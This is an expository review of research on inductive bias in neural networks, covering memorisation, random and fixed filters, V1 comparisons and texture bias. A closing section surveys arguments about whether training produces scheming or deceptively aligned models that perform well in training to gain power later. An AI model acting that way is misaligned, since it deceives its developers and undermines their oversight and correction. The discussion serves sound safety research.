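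In a network with one convolutional layer, researchers replaced the filters pre-trained on random labels with new random filters that had the same covariance. The new filters gave the same advantage to within measurement error, so the benefit came from the covariance rather than from any particular filter. The researchers then built filters for a network with three convolutional layers without using random labels. They made the first layer's filters from the principal components of the image patches, passed the images through that layer, and made the next layer's filters from its outputs in the same way. The table shows the network's accuracy after training on real labels.

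| Layers built from the data | Training accuracy, 100 steps | Test accuracy, 100 steps | Training accuracy, 1,000 steps | Test accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 34% | 33% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 38% | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |

After 1,000 steps, the constructed filters had raised training accuracy by 10 percentage points but test accuracy by only 3. They mainly helped the network fit its training data sooner. In the VGG16 experiment, the pre-trained network learned faster on real labels but ended with lower test accuracy than one trained from scratch. Pre-training slightly improved test accuracy in a few of the other settings.

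Pre-training can also slow later training. It did so in the same VGG16 architecture with 50 random classes instead of 5, fewer passes through the data, and slightly different starting weights and step size. Maennel and colleagues traced the slowdown to the later layers, where many ReLU units began to output zero for almost every image when the task changed. A unit that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so it cannot recover, and the network loses part of its capacity. In a smaller network, widening the layer after the convolutions from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm. The state of the later layers can therefore outweigh the benefit of well-aligned early layers.

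### Where networks memorise

If early layers learn similar features from true and false labels, memorisation should happen mainly in later layers. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues found evidence for this in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100, trained networks until the networks had memorised the shuffled labels, and measured how easily a linear boundary could separate the classes in each layer. In VGG-16, mislabelled images stayed grouped by their true class in the early layers, then abruptly became grouped by their false labels in the last few.

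They also reset the last convolutional layer of a fully trained VGG-16 to its weights from earlier in training. The network regained over 90% of its best earlier test accuracy, even though the three layers above kept their final weights.

Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients in the early layers became small only well after memorisation, so small gradients do not explain the difference. They propose that false labels cancel out at the start of training. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 above its average for each of 100 correctly labelled cats. Their combined pull on the weight from this unit to the "cat" output is 100. If 100 images are labelled "cat" at random, the unit's activity is above average about as often as below, and the combined pull is typically only about 10 in either direction. The network therefore begins by learning what correctly labelled images have in common. Before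 it memorised the false labels, it assigned many mislabelled images to their true class.

A network's hidden layers can keep useful information that its output no longer reflects. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained networks on partly random labels and then classified new images using the activity in a single layer. For each class, they found the main directions of that layer's activity across all training images with that label, including mislabelled ones. They then assigned each new image to the class whose directions best matched its activity. In most networks, this method was more accurate than the network's own output for at least one layer.

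This accuracy was well above chance even before training. In a ResNet-18 trained on data with many false labels, some early layers gave better predictions with their random starting weights than the full network gave at any point in training. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the large number of units in these layers, 16,384, may be the reason. Training hardly changed the result in the first layer. Researchers who can read the correct class from an early layer therefore cannot assume that training put the information there or that the network uses it.

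Other experiments contradict the idea that memorisation happens in the last layers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained residual networks and a vision transformer on data in which 10% of the labels were false. Resetting the final layers to their weights from earlier in training had little effect on the memorised labels. In a stricter test, they returned one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels. The reset layer had not been retrained on those images, so the other layers must have held the information.

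Maini and colleagues then switched off units one at a time, starting with the most important for a given image. They had to switch off about a third as many units to change the prediction for a memorised image as for an ordinary one. For memorised images, around five units were often enough, and the units involved were scattered over several layers.

The results are more compatible than they look. Stephenson and colleagues mainly asked whether a reset restored accuracy on new images, while Maini and colleagues asked whether it erased memorised false labels. A network can recover much of its accuracy on new images and still have many false labels memorised.

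Results from language models also conflict. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% false labels. Replacing any one layer with a version that had not memorised the labels usually removed less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks they examined most closely, removing all of it required replacing between seven and ten layers. The layers that mattered most varied with the task and tended to be deeper in tasks on which the model generalised better. By contrast, *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that models given false answers to reasoning problems still computed intermediate steps towards the correct answer, and that the memorised answer appeared only in higher layers.

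The evidence seems strongest for memorisation being a gradual process, with where in the network it happens depending on the task. Even when it involves early layers, a few scattered units would be easy to miss among hundreds of ordinary edge and texture detectors.

### Networks with fixed filters

Researchers have also tested whether networks can generalise without learning their spatial filters. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, split every convolution in a residual network into spatial filters and a step that mixes the channels. They trained only one of the two parts and left the other at its random starting values. When they trained only the mixing step, accuracy was slightly lower than in fully trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the difference disappeared as the networks became wider. Accuracy was far lower when they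 trained only the filters.

The random filters had to differ from one another. Accuracy dropped considerably when every channel used the same nine random filters, and it fell further when every filter averaged its patch. When each filter passed on only the central pixel, the network could not combine information from neighbouring positions, and it failed badly.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, explain why random filters can work so well. If a layer applies filters f₁, f₂ and so on to an image x, and the next step adds up the results with learned weights a₁, a₂ and so on, then

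a₁(f₁ ∗ x) + a₂(f₂ ∗ x) + … = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …) ∗ x

where ∗ stands for moving a filter across the image. The two steps together are equivalent to one new filter. On an image with one channel, a 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, so nine random filters can almost always combine into any 3-by-3 filter, including an edge detector. A network with frozen filters can therefore still learn edge detection.

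Gavrikov and Keuper's results depend on whether the architecture recombines the filter outputs. On CIFAR-10, networks that do so lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy with frozen random filters, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks that recombine the outputs lost 3.2 to 8.2 points, and ResNet-18, which does not, lost 35. Gavrikov and Keuper then added a recombination step to a version of ResNet-18 and increased the number of random filters available for each output. With 64 times as many filters, the accuracy loss fell to about 0.1 points.

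These experiments show that training does not have to adjust each spatial filter, but they do not show that a network can work without useful early features. The combined filters in the first layer became less random as more filters were available. For large 9-by-9 filters, they came close to the learned filters but were never as sharp.

Engineers can also choose the filters by hand. Using the eight idealised filters of Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari lowered a ConvNeXt network's accuracy on ImageNet by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A scattering network goes further by fixing whole layers. It applies wavelets (localised waves much like Gabor filters), records the size of each response, averages nearby responses and repeats the process. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) replaced the first layers of a residual network with a scattering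 network. The correct class was missing from the combined network's five best guesses for 11.4% of ImageNet images, an error rate comparable to ResNet-18's. When trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, the combined network did better than networks that learned every layer.

The advantage with little data suggests that good early features can replace some training examples. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (Morita and Okuno, 2026) tested this with 8,400 greyscale pictures of ten objects. Networks were trained on pictures taken from one distance and tested on pictures from three others, with and without fixed Gabor filters applied to the input. The simplest set of filters had four orientations at a single scale. A larger set added a second scale and filters with shifted stripes.

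| Fixed component | Network and data | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters (Gavrikov and Keuper) | ResNet-18d, ImageNet | 72.6% | 37.9% |
| Random filters, 64 times as many, recombined | ResNet-18d, ImageNet | 72.6% | 72.5% |
| Random filters, 128 times as many, recombined | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Eight idealised filters (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari) | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.5% |
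| Simplest Gabor filters (Morita and Okuno) | ResNet18, ten objects | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Larger set of Gabor filters | ResNet18, ten objects | 92.1% | 94.4% |
| Larger set of Gabor filters | AlexNet, ten objects | 61.9% | 68.6% |

AlexNet, which has few layers, gained most from the Gabor filters. Morita and Okuno found no significant difference for ResNet18, and the simplest set of filters lowered its average accuracy. When they trained ResNet18 on pictures from the shortest distance, that set reduced its accuracy from 90.9% to 80.1%. Gabor filters can therefore lower accuracy if they cover too few scales. The networks kept their learned first layers, so the experiment tests the effect of adding Gabor filters rather than replacing learned ones.

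### Resemblance to the visual cortex

Some researchers take a resemblance to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, as a sign that a network has learned good early features. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) reported a result that seemed to undermine this. The study compared the first layer of a small convolutional network with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 images. It measured how much the network's responses to each pair of images differed, did the same for V1, and correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.053 for an untrained network and 0.022 for a trained one, but the trained network classified 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the untrained one only 10%, which is chance.

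Leutenegger has since added a notice that this result is not robust. His follow-up study, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, used a regression to predict the response of each small region of V1 from each network's activity. With this method, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one at every level of spatial detail, and the same was true for all eight people in a second dataset.

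The follow-up also traced the untrained network's advantage to a pattern of activity in the brain data that was common to all images. If that pattern remains in the data, the measured difference between two images depends largely on how strongly each activates V1 overall, which follows the image's contrast. The comparison then favours a network whose responses vary mainly in overall strength. Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

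In both datasets, simple maps of brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did, so the trained network's lead over the other networks is not strong evidence for its features either. A good match with V1 does not require learned edge detectors, and it cannot show that a network will classify new images correctly.

### Shape and texture

Networks with similar early features can also use them differently. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture indicated different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two classes, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so about 22% of the time. After training on images with randomly altered textures, the same architecture chose the shape about 81% of the time.

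Inspecting the first layer would not have predicted either result. The outline of a cat and the wrinkles of an elephant's skin both consist of edges, so edge detectors can support either answer. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) found that an object's shape could be read from the hidden layers of networks that mostly classified images by texture. Changes to the training images, such as blur and colour distortion, affected this preference for texture much more than the architecture did.

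Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute this description of the preference in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objecting that images with conflicting cues force a choice between them. They removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline rather than the whole object, and newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. Geirhos and colleagues' measurements still describe what networks do when the cues conflict, but they no longer justify the general claim that convolutional networks ignore shape. On either account, the preference depends on how the network combines edges over larger areas.

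### Testing extrapolation directly

Researchers can test directly how a network extends what it has learned to new inputs, instead of inferring this from its features. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced one such test, the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They start with a hypothesis about the structure behind the data, such as the positions, velocities and masses of planets. They then generate many small datasets whose labels depend only on that structure, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare its predictions for other inputs. A model whose bias matches the hypothesis should treat two inputs alike when they have the same underlying state and be able to distinguish them when they do not.

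As in the problem of the seven yes-or-no inputs, the few labels do not determine the other outputs, so how the model fills them in is evidence of its bias.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it did not extrapolate according to Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best described its predictions made no physical sense and differed between samples of solar systems. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat two different positions as alike if both positions allowed the same next moves. Accurate predictions on the original task therefore did not guarantee the expected bias on a related one.

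The probe can test only the hypotheses that researchers think of, and its result reflects the further training as well as the original model. But it measures the choice between possible extensions of the data, which early-layer studies do not.

### Why early features still matter

These results are compatible with early features affecting inductive bias. A network's later layers receive information about the image only through its early ones. If the first layer averages each patch, no later layer can recover the detail it has discarded. Early features can also make some functions easier to learn than others. Suppose the first layer passes on one property of the image with strength 10 and another with strength 1. To produce an output of 1, a later unit needs a weight of 0.1 if it uses the first property, but a weight of 1 if it uses the second. If training penalises squared weights, the penalty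 for using the second property is 100 times as large.

In the experiments, filters that passed on only single pixels made classification almost impossible, while filters built from the principal components of the data made training faster. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters sometimes beat learned ones because they limit the patterns a network can use to overfit.

Early filters can also affect how a network responds to unusual inputs. Cazenavette and colleagues found that networks with random spatial filters were harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes than fully trained networks were. Smoothing the random filters made the networks even more resistant without lowering their accuracy on ordinary images. The difference between random and learned filters disappeared when the networks also trained on altered images.

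The random-label experiments are also compatible with a useful bias in the early layers. A bias towards edges can help only if edges are related to the labels, and random labels are unrelated to anything in the image. The experiments show that early-layer features do not guarantee generalisation, but they do not show how much these features contribute when the labels are real. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest that this contribution depends heavily on the rest of the network, especially on whether it can recombine the filters' outputs.

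## What do arguments about AI safety assume about inductive bias?

Several internal goals can lead an AI model to behave the same way on every training example. Which goal the model acquires therefore depends on inductive bias, just as a network's bias determines the missing outputs in the seven-input problem. No existing theory predicts which goals training favours, so writers on AI safety have had to make assumptions about the bias, and different assumptions lead to very different conclusions.

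### Different goals, same behaviour

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to correct this.

More varied training works here because the two goals lead to different behaviour once the coin moves. It might not work on a model that had a different long-term goal and understood that it was in training. Such a model could perform well because it expected that doing so would bring it power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this scheming, and Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls it deceptive alignment. A scheming model and one with the intended goal would behave alike in training, so Hubinger treats which one we would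 get as a question about inductive bias.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained with standard methods, understands its situation, and is somewhat more capable than people. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts it below 1%. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggest 0.1% or less for scheming that arises spontaneously.

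### Does the path of training matter?

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. Where it is high, they argue, a theory of inductive bias must explain the order in which features are learned. In Hubinger's analysis, if the outcome of training is path dependent, we have to ask what a model learns first and which changes would then improve its performance most. If it is not, similar training runs all end at roughly the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data.

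For the path-dependent case, Hubinger argues as follows:

1. Early in training, the model acquires rough goals that go with good performance, such as going right.
2. Refining these goals brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent also improves the model's knowledge of the world, including the training process.
3. The model comes to know more about what its developers want than its own goals reflect. Its performance would improve if it acted on this knowledge.
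4. Correcting the goals exactly would take many small changes. Making them long-term would be a simpler change, because the model could then work out that performing well now would serve its goals later.
5. Gradient descent is therefore more likely to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith thinks the fourth step needs more support. Training could instead lead the model to value reward for its own sake, which would improve performance just as much. Gradient descent also works in small steps, and it is unclear whether each step from a short-term goal towards a long-term one would raise the reward. Hubinger himself thinks the argument is weaker when the training objective is simple, such as predicting text.

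The evidence on path dependence is mixed. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence for it, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that trained networks resemble random draws from the prior as evidence against it. Carlsmith points out that these results are compatible. Suppose training works exactly like a random draw between two functions that fit the data, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Two training runs would then produce different functions 48% of the time, even though the path of training had no effect on the outcome.

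Carlsmith therefore separates sensitivity to the random starting weights from sensitivity to the order in which training builds a model. He guesses that the order matters, while Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022. There may be no single answer, since Das and colleagues' experiments on starting weights gave different results for different optimisers and settings.

### Counting goals

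If the path does not matter, we can compare the finished models directly. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps:

1. A model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins in the current episode.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve it.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that perform well than non-schemers.
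4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The last step treats all the individual models as equally probable. Carlsmith doubts this, and compares the assumption to predicting where someone will eat by counting restaurants. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant.

Carlsmith also shows that selection can quickly overcome a large numerical advantage for scheming goals. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would offset this advantage, and large training runs may have more than a million. The calculation assumes that training selects against schemers in some way. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways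 for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to dismiss it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

### The simplest goal

Hubinger also argues from simplicity. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between schemers and other models. The intended goal may take a lot of information to specify, while a schemer can have the simplest long-term goal available. If training favours simple models, it should favour schemers.

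Carlsmith replies that a simpler goal may save a model very few parameters. A capable model must understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal, so the goal only has to point to one of them. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

However, a small share of the parameters could make a large difference to the probability. If every extra bit halved the probability of a solution, a solution that needed 50 fewer bits would be about 10^15 times as probable. The known upper limit on P(f) has a similar form, but nobody has measured the corresponding probabilities for goals.

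Carlsmith has two further objections. First, if training selected very strongly for simple goals, it might give a model the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen had played no part in its training. He finds such predictions implausible. Second, a preference for simple functions may help networks predict because real patterns tend to be simple, but this reason does not carry over to goals, because there is generally no true goal for the model to discover.

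Scheming also takes more computation, because a schemer has to work out why it should perform well, while a model with the intended goal can act on it directly. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would count against schemers, and Carlsmith guesses that this outweighs any advantage schemers get from having a simpler goal.

### The same count applied to generalisation

Belrose and Pope object that the counting argument, applied to ordinary learning, would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two numbers, each up to four digits long. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so more than 10^430,000,000 functions fit the training data. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong, yet trained networks do generalise.

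Critics of counting arguments about AI object to their use of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Both counts leave out the process that selects among the possibilities.

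This is a strong objection to step 4 of the counting argument, but generalisation is an imperfect parallel for scheming. A network that has only memorised its training sums will fail on a test set of new ones, whereas a schemer could do well on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data. The success of deep learning shows that the most numerous functions need not be the most probable, but it doesn't show which of two goals training favours when a model with either would do well on the test set.

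### Counting programs or weights

Hubinger replied that one should count the programs that implement each function instead of the functions themselves. Suppose a program has 100 bits and a general rule needs 20 of them. The other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 programs implement the rule. Storing the training examples one by one takes 70 bits, which leaves 30 to determine the outputs on other inputs, so only 2^30 programs memorise the examples. Those programs compute up to 2^30 different functions, but the general rule has 2^50 times as many programs as all of them together.

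This kind of count predicts generalisation, but it can still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that names a particular goal, and arbitrary bits can make up the difference in length.

The result depends on what a schemer needs besides a goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify. In a schemer, those bits can take any value, but it needs extra instructions for working out that good performance serves its goal. If these instructions take 10 bits, schemers outnumber models with the intended goal by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. If they take 40 bits, models with the intended goal outnumber schemers by 2^10 to 1, or about a thousand to one.

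Byrnes thinks we should not count the reasoning needed for scheming as added complexity, because the argument concerns powerful systems that can already plan and deceive. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning might need parameters of its own. They disagree about how much complexity scheming would add to a capable model, which nobody has measured.

Belrose denies that program length is the right framework for neural networks. Hubinger would be happy to count settings of the weights, which would mean weighting each function by the volume of weight space it occupies, as P(f) does. But he doesn't think anyone understands the weights well enough to do so.

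### Theory and its substitutes

Skalse (2020), in *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, argues that alignment researchers should follow the theory of generalisation closely, because advanced AI will probably contain neural networks or something similar and we need to predict how it will behave in new situations. He thinks understanding inductive bias is central to making these predictions. It could explain why networks work at all and why small changes to an input can fool them, and help us tell whether they might develop internal objectives of their own. He recommends the research on P(f), to which he contributed, as a candidate theory.

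In 2021, a researcher working under Hubinger's supervision proposed collecting empirical findings in place of the missing theory. Each entry in this "evidence set" would describe a finding, how well established it was, and whether it was likely to hold in larger models. A theory of inductive bias would have to explain these findings, and safety researchers could reject claims about training that conflicted with them.

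In one study, researchers trained language models on text with the words shuffled within each sentence. After further training, these models did nearly as well on many tasks as models trained on normal text. Probes also appeared to find grammatical information in them, although the shuffling had destroyed the grammar. If probes can mislead researchers about grammar, they could also mislead them about a model's goals, which are much harder to define.

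The proposal originally included the claim that a single training step does not dramatically change a network's behaviour. Its author moved this to a list of mistakes after a critic pointed out that tiny changes can reverse a choice between two closely matched actions. The author also acknowledged that it was unclear how well a collection of such claims could predict anything. The collection can help rule out general claims about training, but it cannot rank two goals that fit every entry equally well.

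A more recent theoretical paper, *You Are What You Eat* (2025), argues that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, so researchers need to know how data shape a model's internal structure. Human values are complex, so the preference for simpler solutions that singular learning theory describes could lead a model to learn a simplistic and dangerous substitute for them. This risk exists even if the model does not scheme and its behaviour in training is imperfect.

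*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI today with the early steam age, when engineers needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. Skalse agrees that a theory is needed but doubts that singular learning theory is the right one. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he denies that it explains generalisation. His main objections are that it mostly ignores which function each setting of the weights computes, and that it relies on the limit of infinite data.

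### From edges to goals

The early-learning findings most relevant to these arguments are those about order, because they support the general idea that early learning can affect the final outcome. But the experiments compared features such as colour and shape. Hubinger's argument depends on a model understanding its training before it has acquired exactly the intended goal, and experiments on images cannot establish that order.

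Early-layer features are less informative, because networks trained for quite different tasks share many of them. Two models with different goals could therefore have nearly identical early layers.

The extrapolation is weakest when Belrose and Pope use the preference for low frequencies as evidence against scheming. They argue that a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, which would require a high-frequency function. But whether a cue is subtle depends on how the network represents the input. Adding the word "not" changes little of a sentence but can reverse its meaning. If a later layer represents that difference clearly, the rest of the network can respond to it with a simple function. Rahaman and colleagues' flower-shaped curve had a similar effect, making a fast wave a simple function of position.

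Belrose and Pope's view of goals offers a partial defence. They regard a goal as a convenient description of a system's behaviour and reject the idea that an AI has a separate internal goal that explains it. On this view, evidence about the functions that networks favour is also evidence about goals. Critics reply that people seem to have internal goals, which could change while their abilities stayed largely the same. Even if Belrose and Pope are right, experiments with edges or sine waves do not test the behaviour in question, which occurs in situations unlike those in training.

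One participant in the discussion of their essay argued that, in the coin experiment, a vast number of strange rules would have fitted the few episodes in which the coin moved, yet the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes replied that the agent was far too limited to scheme. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can favour a sensible rule over strange ones, but it doesn't test whether training would favour a sensible rule over scheming.

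Modern language models first learn from large amounts of human text, and developers then train them further to behave in particular ways. The inductive bias in this second stage depends on what the model has already learned, so the prior of a network with random weights is a poor guide to the goals the model might acquire.
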